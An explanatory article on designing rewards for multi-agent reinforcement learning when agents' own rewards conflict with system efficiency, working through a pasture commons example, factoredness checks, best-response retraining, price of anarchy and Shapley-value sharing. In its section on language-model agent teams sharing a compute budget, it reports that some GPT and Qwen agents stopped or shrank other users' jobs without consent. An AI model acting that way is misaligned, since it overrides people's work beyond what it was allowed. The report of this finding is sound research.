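# Designing rewards for multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents' own goals conflict with system efficiency

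## Agents that share a system: terms and a worked example

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to control traffic signals and air traffic, schedule electricity generators and route data through networks. The designer of such a system usually has some measure of its overall performance, such as the total delay on a road network. Each agent learns from a reward, a number it receives after it acts, and this reward depends on the system's performance only if the designer arranges it. Different agents can receive different rewards. The design problem is to choose each agent's reward so that agents improve the system's performance when they increase their own rewards.

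Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called the designer's task an inverse problem. Fields such as economics mostly start from the rules that individuals follow and work out what happens overall, whereas the designer starts from the desired overall result and has to find individual rules that produce it. The system objective, G, is the number the designer wants the whole system to maximise. A local reward, L, depends only on what happens to one agent or to its part of the system. Local rewards are the obvious choice because they are easy to measure and each agent can affect its own. But under local rewards, the system can become congested even when every agent makes the best choice open to it.

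### How an agent learns from reward

A learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward as the environment moves to a new state. An episode is one complete sequence of these steps, from a starting state to an end. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Most methods discount that sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

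Q-learning, one of the most common methods, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.2, an entry is 0, and the action brings a reward of 4,000 and ends the episode. The entry rises to 800. If the same outcome occurs again, it rises to 1,440, and with repetition it approaches 4,000. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally picks one at random, because otherwise it might never find out that a rarely tried action earns more reward.

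The update uses only r, not the designer's purpose, so anything the reward leaves out has no influence on the policy unless it is correlated with something the reward includes.

### Several learners at once

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these choices form the joint action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the joint action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means. Each agent i then receives a reward given by its own function, Rᵢ(s, a, s′), where a is now the joint action. With a single agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning. *When Is a Game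 a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the difficulties of the multi-agent case to two changes in the definition: the action becomes a tuple in which each agent chooses one entry, and the reward becomes a list with one number per agent.

The designer can often choose those reward functions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots. The designer could reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or give all the robots the same reward whenever any of them completes an order. The agents face a different game in each version, even though the shelves and robots are the same.

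Designers use many learners, rather than a single learner that chooses the whole joint action and receives G as its reward, for two reasons. Limits on communication sometimes rule out a single learner, as with cars in a city or robots on a search-and-rescue mission. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with seven actions each have 7²⁰ joint actions, about 80 quadrillion, which is too many for a table of Q-values, while twenty separate learners need only seven entries each per state.

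An independent learner is an agent that runs its own learning algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Albrecht and colleagues note that independent learners often match far more elaborate methods. Garrido-Merchán states that if all the other agents keep to fixed policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the best response to theirs. When the others are learning too, their policies change from one episode to the next, so the agent's environment also changes, and the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

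The usual reference point for what such a group of learners will settle on is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. Let Uᵢ be agent i's expected return, π the joint policy, and π₋ᵢ the policies of all agents except i. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. A game can have several equilibria of very different value, and all of them may be poor.

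The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example of a game with a poor equilibrium. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, both receive −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −5. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whether the other agent cooperates (0 instead of −1) or defects (−3 instead of −5). Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that gives an agent a higher reward than any alternative, whatever the others do. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both agents are worse off there than under mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is a game with this structure, in which individually better choices lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

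### The pasture game

*Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) bases a social dilemma for twenty agents on the tragedy of the commons, an old story about overgrazing. The numbers in this example are small enough to work through by hand.

Twenty agents share a pasture, and each decides how many of its own animals to graze there, from 0 to 6. The pasture has a capacity of 80 animals. Up to that number, every animal gains 1,000 in value. Each animal above capacity lowers the gain of every animal on the pasture by 15, because there is less to eat and the food is worse. If n is the total number of animals, the gain per animal is

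g(n) = 1,000 if n ≤ 80, and g(n) = 1,000 − 15 (n − 80) if n > 80.

When all twenty agents keep the maximum number of animals, there are 120 animals and the gain per animal is 400. Agent i, with aᵢ animals on the pasture, receives the local reward Lᵢ = g(n) × aᵢ. The system objective is the total gain, G = g(n) × n. The example takes G as given and doesn't address whether total gain is the right objective.

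This is a very simple Markov game. Each agent observes only how many of its own animals are on the pasture, and its action sets that number for the next step. Mannion and colleagues ran one version with a single step per episode and another with twelve steps, dividing each gain by twelve in the longer version to make the totals comparable. The gain at each step depends only on the animals present at that step, so overgrazing does no lasting damage. This makes the model closer to congestion on a road than to the collapse of a fishery. If damage carried over from one step to the next, overgrazing would also reduce later gains.

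G reaches its maximum of 80,000 when the animals exactly fill the capacity, for instance when every agent grazes four and earns 4,000. If one agent then adds a fifth animal, the total becomes 81 and the gain per animal falls to 985. That agent earns 5 × 985 = 4,925, which is 925 more than before. The other nineteen agents earn 15 less on each of their 76 animals, a combined loss of 1,140. G falls by 215 to 81 × 985 = 79,785.

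The 1,140 is an externality, the gain or loss that one agent's action causes to the others. It changes the rewards of the other nineteen agents by 60 each but is not part of the reward of the agent that caused it. Each of the nineteen would struggle to tell a change this small from the noise of the others' experiments. The table below repeats the calculation from other starting points.

| Animals per agent | Total animals | Gain per animal | L of each agent | G | One agent adds an animal: change in its own L | Change in the others' combined L | Change in G |
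|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 | +925 | −1,140 | −215 |
| 5 | 100 | 700 | 3,500 | 70,000 | +610 | −1,425 | −815 |
| 6 | 120 | 400 | 2,400 | 48,000 | at the limit | at the limit | at the limit |

When each agent has three animals, L and G do not conflict. The pasture has spare capacity, so an extra animal harms nobody and raises both L and G. The conflict begins at capacity. Beyond that point, an agent that follows its own reward keeps adding animals even though this lowers G, and the damage per animal grows as the pasture fills.

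The table covers only cases where all the agents start out alike, so it does not show that six animals is a dominant choice. To show this, consider an agent with a animals, where a is at most 5, and let the other agents choose any numbers. If the pasture is below capacity, one more animal earns its owner 1,000. If the pasture is at or above capacity, the new animal brings in the present gain g(n), but all of the owner's animals, including the new one, then earn 15 less. The owner's reward therefore changes by g(n) − 15(a + 1). The worst case is a pasture with 119 animals, five of them the agent's own. The present gain is then 415 and the deduction is 90, so the agent gains 325. Adding an animal always raises the owner's reward, so six is better than any smaller number, whatever the other nineteen agents choose.

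The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for every agent to graze six animals. This gives a G of 48,000, which is 0.6 of the best achievable value, a ratio game theorists call the price of anarchy. Each agent earns 2,400, compared with 4,000 if all grazed four. If one agent drops to four while the rest stay at six, its reward falls from 2,400 to 1,720, even though G rises by 2,740. An agent that grazes six while all the others graze four earns 5,820.

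The dilemma is harder to see when only some agents are greedy. Suppose some agents graze six and the rest four. With up to eleven greedy agents, each of them earns more than the 4,000 it would earn if every agent grazed four. With twelve, each greedy agent earns only 3,840 and each restrained agent 2,560, yet any restrained agent could still gain by switching to six. So for more than half of the shift from universal restraint to universal greed, an observer who looked only at the greedy agents' rewards would see them earning more than they could under the best joint policy.

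Independent learners do overgraze the pasture. Mannion and colleagues trained twenty Q-learners on L for 20,000 episodes and repeated the experiment fifty times. Over the last 2,000 episodes of the one-step game, the agents grazed an average of 117.18 animals and G averaged 51,617. In the twelve-step game, they averaged 118.82 animals and G averaged 49,282. When agents chose at random in the one-step game, G averaged 59,925, because they put only about 60 animals on the pasture, which is below its capacity. G therefore started fairly high and fell as the learners trained. Random exploration, which had nearly stopped by the last 2,000 episodes, explains roughly one animal of the shortfall from 120. In the one-step game, some agents had presumably also settled on five animals, which reduces their reward only slightly.

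In general, it is not obvious that learners will reach an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis of idealised independent Q-learners in two-agent games, in which learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma can fluctuate chaotically and receive more reward on average than they would at equilibrium. Still, a dominant action is the easiest kind of equilibrium behaviour to learn. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent which observes only its own reward can learn from experience that an action is dominated, because that action yields less reward under every policy the others might follow. The changing environment that troubles independent learners elsewhere does little to stop them learning the dominant action here, because the best action stays the same even when the size of its reward changes.

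In the pasture example, the local rewards add up to G for any joint action, because the sum of g(n) × aᵢ over all agents is g(n) × n. Rewards with this property are called budget-balanced. They distribute exactly the value the system produces, so if every agent's reward rises, G rises too. But an agent can still gain from an action that lowers G, because its incentive depends on how its own reward changes when it alone changes its action, and budget balance does not limit that change. In the move from four animals to five, the agent that makes the move gains 925 and the others lose 1,140 in total, so G falls by 215.

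### Who owns the agents

What a designer can do about this depends on whose agents they are. Suppose a single company runs the pasture and all twenty agents. L is then only a training signal. No one's livelihood depends on it, and the company can replace it with any other function of what happens on the pasture, as long as the agents learn to produce a high G. Wolpert and Tumer had this designer in mind when they wrote that the "entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". Such a designer doesn't need auctions or other devices for getting agents to report their preferences honestly, because it set those preferences itself.

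Now suppose that the agents act for twenty shepherds, each of whom owns their animals and keeps the proceeds. L is then a shepherd's income. A designer can charge for extra animals, pay for restraint or impose a limit, but the shepherds already have their own goals and will go on pursuing them. Wolpert and Tumer compare this designer to an anti-trust regulator, whose rules change the rewards for some kinds of business conduct without changing businesses' goals. The regulator may also have to rely on what the owners tell it, and the owners may have reasons to mislead it.

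Agents with different owners are becoming common in computing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that draw on one shared credit for an online service. Each agent advances its own task by using the service freely, and none has an incentive to conserve, because an agent that holds back loses out to those that do not. Together they use up the credit well before it renews, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little.

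*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports an experiment in a similar setting. AI agents handled requests from between four and sixteen researchers, using a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Either each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, or a single agent served everyone. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the optimum, compared with 64% for the single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

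These results show that giving each user a separate agent can leave the group much worse off, but the mechanism is only partly the one in the pasture example. The agents were language models following users' instructions during the experiment, not learning from a local reward. In teams of sixteen, only 10% of the Sonnet 5 agents ever acted, against 66% in teams of four, so a rush to spend the budget was not the main problem. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value out of the budget. The teams did better at every size, although each researcher kept a separate agent and the same requests. Some of the loss therefore came from nobody taking charge of priorities, and changing the reward is not the only way to fix that.

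The two positions can also overlap. The developer of a model that serves many customers controls its training, and could reward it for good results across a whole group of users. But the developer does not control what each customer asks for, and a customer whose agent gives way too readily to other people's agents may well switch to another developer.

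## Checking whether local rewards conflict with the system's goal

The pasture's formulas are simple enough that we can prove selfish agents will overgraze it. A designer of a traffic or computing system rarely has such a proof, but can usually test for a conflict in a simulator. The designer first changes one agent's action and checks whether that agent's reward and G move in the same direction. The designer then trains all the agents and compares the result with simple baselines. Finally, the designer freezes the trained agents and retrains one of them to see whether it can increase its own reward.

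### Changing one action at a time

The check that takes the least computation requires no training. The designer takes a joint action, changes one agent's action, keeps the others fixed, and records whether L and G rise or fall. If they always move in the same direction, L is factored. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on assigning credit in cooperative teams, gives the strict condition that, for any two actions of one agent and any actions of its teammates, the difference in the agent's reward must have the same sign as the difference in G.

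Many local rewards fail that condition somewhere, so it helps to know how often they fail. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, defined a degree of factoredness for this. At a joint state z, it is

F(z) = (number of alternatives z′ with [L(z) − L(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) ÷ (number of alternatives z′)

where each z′ differs from z only in the part that belongs to the agent under test. A score of 1 means that L and G agreed about every alternative. The formula counts a tie as a disagreement, even when neither L nor G changes, so it understates the agreement in systems where many actions make no difference.

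An agent in the pasture has seven possible actions, which make 21 pairs to compare. If the other nineteen agents have 74 animals or fewer between them, L and G agree on all 21 pairs, because the pasture has room for six more animals. If the others have 80 or more, L and G disagree on every pair. If the others graze four each, for a total of 76, L and G agree on 18 of the 21 pairs, a score of 0.86. This high score can mislead, because the three disagreements are the pairs formed by four, five and six animals, the choices that decide whether the agents overgraze. The formula weights these pairs the same as the choice between zero animals and one.

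The choice of states to sample matters even more. When agents act at random, the other nineteen together have 57 animals on average and exceed 74 only about 2% of the time, so L scores about 0.99. A designer who sampled only random play would conclude that L was almost perfectly safe, yet L scores 0 when the others all graze six animals each. Agogino and Tumer sampled states from agents that acted at random. They warned that states recorded during learning might give different results, although they found little difference in their own problem.

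In their problem, thirty simulated rovers explored a plane with points of interest. G counted only the closest observation of each point, while the local reward treated each rover as if it were alone. A rover could therefore get a high local reward for visiting a point that another rover had already observed from closer by, even though the visit added nothing to G. Agogino and Tumer plotted the score against how close a rover was to the points and to other rovers. In part of the plot, the local reward and G agreed less often than chance. A designer can use such a plot to see where a reward conflicts with G. In the harder version of the problem, where the points moved every episode, they reported that choosing a good reward this way was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

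The check also records only the direction of a change, not its size, so a move that barely lowers G counts the same as one that lowers it severely. It also covers only one state at a time. If overgrazing killed the grass for later steps, L and G could be aligned now and conflict later, and the designer would have to compare whole returns instead of single rewards.

### Comparing trained agents with baselines

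Training shows how much the disagreements lower G, but only if the designer has baselines to compare the result with. Three are useful: agents that act at random, agents that always take the selfish action, and a central planner that chooses every agent's action to maximise G. Mannion and colleagues ran all three on the pasture problem.

| Behaviour | G, one-step game | G, twelve-step game | Share of optimum, one-step game |
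|---|---|---|---|
| Central plan, four animals each | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1.00 |
| Random actions | 59,925 | 59,762 | 0.75 |
| Q-learners trained on L | 51,617 | 49,282 | 0.65 |
| Greedy, six animals each | 48,000 | 48,000 | 0.60 |

The Q-learners did worse than agents that had learned nothing, by a margin far too large to be chance over fifty runs, and they finished close to the greedy agents. These two comparisons rule out the explanation that the Q-learners were mediocre and needed more training, which would seem plausible if they were compared only with the central plan.

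G falls as training goes on because the agents learn to overfill the pasture. They start out much like random agents, with the pasture below capacity, and each then learns that adding an animal increases its own reward. Adding animals also raises G until the total reaches 80. When the pasture becomes full, an extra animal still increases the agent's own reward, only by a little less, so the agents keep adding them. Once the total passes about 110, G is lower than it was under random play, and more training lowers it further.

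Because the local rewards add up to G, the average agent's reward also fell, from about 2,996 under random play to 2,581 after training. For a single learner in a fixed environment, a reward that falls during training usually indicates a bug, but in a group this can happen even when every learner is working properly. One way to distinguish the two cases is to change the reward and keep the learning algorithm. When Mannion and colleagues rewarded every agent with G instead of L, the same Q-learners averaged 79,367 in the one-step game, so the algorithm could find a good joint policy.

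The central plan is the hardest baseline to obtain. In the pasture example it takes one line of algebra, but in a large system the designer may have to use the best plan a search can find. The true optimum may be higher than what that plan achieves, in which case the agents reach a smaller fraction of the optimum than it appears.

### Retraining one agent against the others

The last step is to freeze every trained policy except one and let that agent learn again from its own reward. With the others fixed, it faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard methods work. The quantity of interest is how much it gains. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning in games, defines agent i's incentive to deviate from a joint policy π as

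δᵢ(π) = Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)

where πᵢ* is a best response, the policy that earns agent i the most against the others' present policies. If δᵢ is zero for every agent, π is a Nash equilibrium. If no δᵢ exceeds some small number ε, π is an approximate one. The sum of δᵢ over all agents, called NashConv, measures how far the whole group is from equilibrium.

Retraining finds only an approximate best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured the error in two-player games small enough to solve exactly. Learned responses won 97% to almost 100% of what an exact best response would win when their values were stored in a table, and 86% to 97% when they used neural networks. In a much larger version of poker, the learned response won only 69% of what was available from an opponent that always calls. A clear gain from retraining therefore shows that an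 agent can increase its own reward by changing its behaviour, but finding no gain may only mean that the retrained agent did not learn well enough.

It also helps to repeat the step at several points in training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trained a separate challenger for each seat. The challengers won about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions.

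A designer should run this test on both the joint policy that the system is meant to reach and the one it did reach. Suppose all twenty pasture agents graze four animals each, and then one retrains. It learns to graze six and earns 5,820 instead of 4,000, while G falls from 80,000 to 79,540. The best joint policy is thus unstable under L, and its NashConv is 36,400, because each of the twenty agents could gain 1,820 by retraining alone. If all twenty graze six, no agent gains by retraining, so NashConv is zero. A designer who only minimised NashConv would therefore choose overgrazing.

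*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) makes a similar point about the board game Diplomacy. Agents could all play moves fixed in advance and unite against any agent that deviates. No agent would then gain by deviating, even though they might all be playing the game badly.

The retrained agent's gain is therefore informative only alongside the change in G. If the agent gains and G falls, the rewards conflict at that joint policy. If both rise, the agents have not finished learning or have failed to coordinate, and their rewards are not the obstacle. If the agent gains nothing and G is still poor, the group may be stuck in a bad equilibrium.

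### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Two ratios describe how bad the equilibria are. Let G* be the best achievable value of the system objective. Then

price of anarchy = G at the worst equilibrium ÷ G*

price of stability = G at the best equilibrium ÷ G*

Both ratios equal 1 when no efficiency is lost. Many authors invert them, so that larger numbers are worse. When the system objective is a cost to minimize, the ratio that matches the convention used here is the best achievable cost divided by the equilibrium cost.

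The pasture has only one equilibrium under L, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 48,000/80,000 = 0.6. The two ratios can differ even in a very small game. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two drivers and two roads, where the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. If the drivers take different roads, each has a delay of 1 and neither gains by switching. If both choose by coin toss, neither can gain by changing alone, but each has an expected delay of 1.5 because they meet on the same road half the time. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

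The difference between the ratios affects which remedy to choose. Garrido-Merchán describes this difference as the amount a designer could recover by steering agents to a better equilibrium. The two drivers only need to agree on who takes which road, and their rewards can stay the same. Selfish pasture agents have no better equilibrium to agree on, so no such agreement would hold, and either their rewards or the rules have to change.

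Garrido-Merchán also suggests using the price of anarchy to judge whether the learning algorithm is at fault. Independent agents with the given rewards should fall short of the optimum by as much as the price of anarchy implies, and any further shortfall is a failure of learning. Mannion and colleagues' learners reached 0.65 of the optimum in the one-step game, slightly above the equilibrium's 0.6. An algorithm that optimised L more exactly would have lowered G to 48,000.

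For some kinds of system, the ratio has a known lower bound, so the designer need not compute the equilibria. When many small drivers choose routes and delays grow linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is never below 0.75. When each agent controls a whole unit of traffic, the bound is 0.4. Bounds like these often come from a property called smoothness. Suppose the system cost is the sum of the agents' costs. The game is smooth if there are numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1 such that, for any two joint actions a and a*,

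Σ costᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ cost(a*) + μ cost(a)

Let a be an equilibrium and a* the optimum. No agent gains by switching alone to its part of the optimum, so cost(a) is no larger than the sum on the left. Therefore cost(a) ≤ λ cost(a*) + μ cost(a), and the price of anarchy is at least (1 − μ)/λ.

The same argument covers some learners that never reach an equilibrium. An agent's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss it would have had by playing the best single action throughout. If every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, no agent does worse on average than if it had always played its part of the optimum. The bound then applies to the average loss over time.

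### When the learners do not settle

That guarantee depends on regret becoming small within the time that matters, and with many agents it may not. Chotibut and colleagues studied a case that looks harmless. A large population chooses between two roads, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. In equilibrium the drivers minimise total delay, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. Each driver learns with multiplicative weights, a standard method that lowers the probability of an action according to its latest cost. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, and b is that share in equilibrium, the next share is

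x′ = x ÷ [x + (1 − x) exp(a (x − b))]

The number a is the total traffic multiplied by a term that depends on the learning rate, so more traffic has the same effect as faster learning. With either one, more drivers leave a road at the same time when it is too busy.

If the two roads are identical, b is 0.5. With a = 20 and 60% of drivers starting on the first road, only 17% are there one round later. That share then rises to 99% and falls below 1%, and from then on almost all drivers switch roads every round. For identical roads, the formula gives a threshold of a = 8. Small disturbances die out below this threshold and grow into this cycle above it. Chotibut and colleagues proved that when the equilibrium split is uneven, enough traffic makes the system chaotic.

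As a grows, the average delay in the identical-roads case approaches twice the optimum, so the drivers do about half as well as a price of anarchy of 1 would suggest. Yet each road's traffic, averaged over time, is exactly its equilibrium share, so a designer who looked only at average traffic would find nothing wrong. The designer has to measure the delays in each round and then average them, because a crowded road adds more delay than an empty one removes.

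The smoothness theorem still holds for these drivers, but their regret is too large for it to be useful. Lowering the learning rate helps for a given amount of traffic. But even if the rate falls steadily, a large population can stay in the bad regime for an arbitrarily long time, and one that keeps growing may never leave it. Testing with fewer agents makes this problem more likely to go unnoticed until deployment.

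Agents that do not learn can overcorrect in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen language-model agents each submitted one job to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the last round, all sixteen chose A. The ten whose jobs A had rejected then all moved to B, which left A idle, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. This happened in all twelve groups. When the agents could not see the request counts, those that had been rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

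### Groups that do badly without a conflict of rewards

A poor result against the baselines does not prove that the agents' rewards conflict with G, since it may have other causes, such as a failure to coordinate. Experiments with language-model agents show that these two problems can look similar to an observer. The agents followed instructions in a prompt and did not learn from a local reward, so the experiments are weak evidence of how learning agents would behave.

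*Worse Together* calculated the exact optimum by comparing every combination of jobs that fit the shared computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving every user, which the paper calls the coordinator, reached 64% of that optimum, while the team reached 30%. About half of the team's shortfall therefore remained even when one agent made all the decisions. With Claude Sonnet 5, more than three quarters of it remained. A designer who compared the team only with the optimum would have blamed the team's whole shortfall on the division into separate agents. Teams that could not exchange messages reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

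Greed was not the main cause, since a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Sonnet 5: 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also lost value through late starts and, above all, through spending on jobs that they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per episode. But episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, whereas in the pasture, taking more for oneself lowers the total.

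Teams recovered much of the lost value without any change in whom the agents served. In a related test, four agents competed to get code changes merged before a deadline, and the teams delivered about 80% of the best achievable value, compared with just over 90% for the coordinator. Adding a lead agent, telling everyone the order of priority and having the lead drop the last change raised the teams' result to 97%, although in only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order and no lead. In a simulated clinic where each agent tried to book an urgent appointment for one patient, firmer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

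The last round of the server experiment allows a more exact diagnosis because it is a small game with known numbers. Nine jobs remain. Server A can process six and server B two, so the group can complete at most eight. Server A has just recovered from a failure, and the official status report still lists it as unavailable, but every agent sees a record of a successful request there. Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to complete its own job and gave no goal for the group. Four of the five models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly every request to server A and completed about 6.0 jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured server B and completed 4.9.

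The deviation test shows that L and G don't conflict here. With all nine agents on A, each has a 6/9 chance of success. Moving to B would guarantee an agent success and raise the group's total from six jobs to seven, so a perfectly selfish agent would have helped the group. If seven agents choose A and two choose B, all eight places are used and nobody gains by switching, so the price of stability is 1. Even if the agents could not coordinate and each chose A with the equilibrium probability of 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

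All nine agents received identical prompts, so they tended to make the same choice. Telling them that nine agents were competing did not solve this problem, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. When all the agents in a group of GPT-6.1 Sol agents saw the same number, the group completed 5.12 jobs on average. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that agents within each group had different ones, the average rose to 7.25. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, from 5.50 to 7.25, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to A.

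## Dividing each resource's reward among its users

When L conflicts with G, the smallest change a designer can make to the reward is to keep it local and alter only how agents at the same resource split what it produces. This suits the many systems in which G is a sum of values produced at separate resources, such as servers, roads, or sectors that sensors watch. Let S be the set of agents using resource r, and let Wᵣ(S) be the value r produces, so that G is the sum of Wᵣ(S) over all resources. A sharing rule sets how much each agent in S receives, and an agent's reward is the sum of its shares over the resources it uses.

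The most familiar rule is division by use, which gives each user a share in proportion to the amount it uses. The pasture is a single resource that produces G = g(n) × n, and agent i owns aᵢ of the n animals, so its share is

(aᵢ / n) × G = (aᵢ / n) × g(n) × n = g(n) × aᵢ = Lᵢ

The local reward that led to overgrazing is therefore exactly division by use, which helps explain why agents overgraze. When one agent goes from four animals to five and the others stay at four, G falls by only 0.3%, but the agent's share of G rises from 5% to 6.2%, so its reward increases.

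Equal shares remove that incentive, because every user of a resource receives the same amount however much it uses. On a single pasture that everyone uses, each agent would receive a twentieth of G, which is a team reward. Equal shares differ from a team reward only when agents choose among several resources, and in that case they have other problems.

### Equal shares and the Shapley value

In *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* (2008), Marden and Wierman gave an example in which two agents each pick one of two resources, here called A and B. Resource A produces 6 if agent 1 uses it alone, 4 if agent 2 uses it alone, and 6 if both use it. Resource B produces 5, 1 and 10 in the same three cases. The table gives the rewards of agents 1 and 2, in that order, under three sharing rules.

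| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | G | Equal shares | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |
| A, B | 7 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| B, A | 9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| B, B | 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 5 |

Suppose the agents start together at A under equal shares and take turns choosing their best response. Agent 1 moves to B, which raises its reward from 3 to 5. Agent 2 follows, raising its reward from 4 to 5. Agent 1 then returns to A, where it gets 6 alone. This leaves agent 2 with 1 at B, so it returns to A for 3. The agents are back where they started, and G has gone from 6 to 9, 10, 7 and back to 6. No joint choice is stable, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomises. It has an equilibrium in which each agent picks A with probability 1/3, and G averages about 8.7.

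Marden and Wierman attributed the problem to a mismatch between what agents receive and what they contribute. At B, agent 1 receives 5 whether or not agent 2 is there, even though the two produce far more together than the sum of what each produces alone.

The Shapley value, an older idea from the theory of cooperative games, corrects this mismatch. Imagine that the users of a resource arrive one at a time and that each receives the value its arrival adds. The Shapley value is a user's average receipt over all possible orders of arrival. For agent i in a set of users S, it is

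φᵢ(S) = Σ [ |T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] × [ Wᵣ(T with i) − Wᵣ(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of users other than i, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of agents in T. With two users there are only two orders. If agent 1 arrives first at B, it adds 5 and agent 2 then adds another 5. If agent 2 arrives first, it adds 1 and agent 1 adds 9. The averages are 7 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. At A, the same calculation gives 4 and 2. The shares always add up to what the resource produces, so the Shapley value is budget-balanced.

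With these rewards the cycle disappears. If agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at A, agent 1 would receive 4 instead of 5 by moving, and agent 2 would receive 3 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium, and its G is 9. The best joint choice, with both agents at B, still isn't stable, because agent 2 receives 3 there and could get 4 by moving to A.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, point out, however, that equal shares and the Shapley value coincide when a resource's value depends only on how many agents use it, and that a pure equilibrium then always exists. Shares proportional to fixed, unequal weights do not guarantee one, even for such resources.

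### Potential games

The Shapley value guarantees an equilibrium because it produces a potential game. Such a game has a function of the joint action, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the example, the potential under the Shapley value is 8 when both agents are at A, 7 when agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at B, 9 when agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at A, and 8 when both are at B. If agent 1 moves from A to B while agent 2 stays at A, its reward rises from 4 to 5 and the potential rises from 8 to 9. Agents that improve their own rewards one at a time keep raising the potential, and because there are finitely many joint actions, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Equal shares cannot have a potential in this example, because it would have to rise with every move of the cycle and still return to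 its starting value.

The potential usually differs from G. In this example, it is highest at the joint choice where G is 9 rather than the one where G is 10.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues fixed the resources' value functions and asked which rules guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever resources are present and whatever options the agents have. They proved that the only such rules are equivalent to generalised weighted Shapley values, in which some orders of arrival may count for more than others or not at all. The designer may compute these values on a substitute value function, but must use the real one if the rule has to be budget-balanced. All these rules produce potential games, at least in the weighted sense that an agent's change in reward is a fixed multiple of the change in the potential. So although many games without a potential have pure equilibria, a designer who needs this guarantee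 can't get a better rule by looking beyond potential games. Earlier theorems of this kind relied on one specially constructed value function, while this one holds for any value functions.

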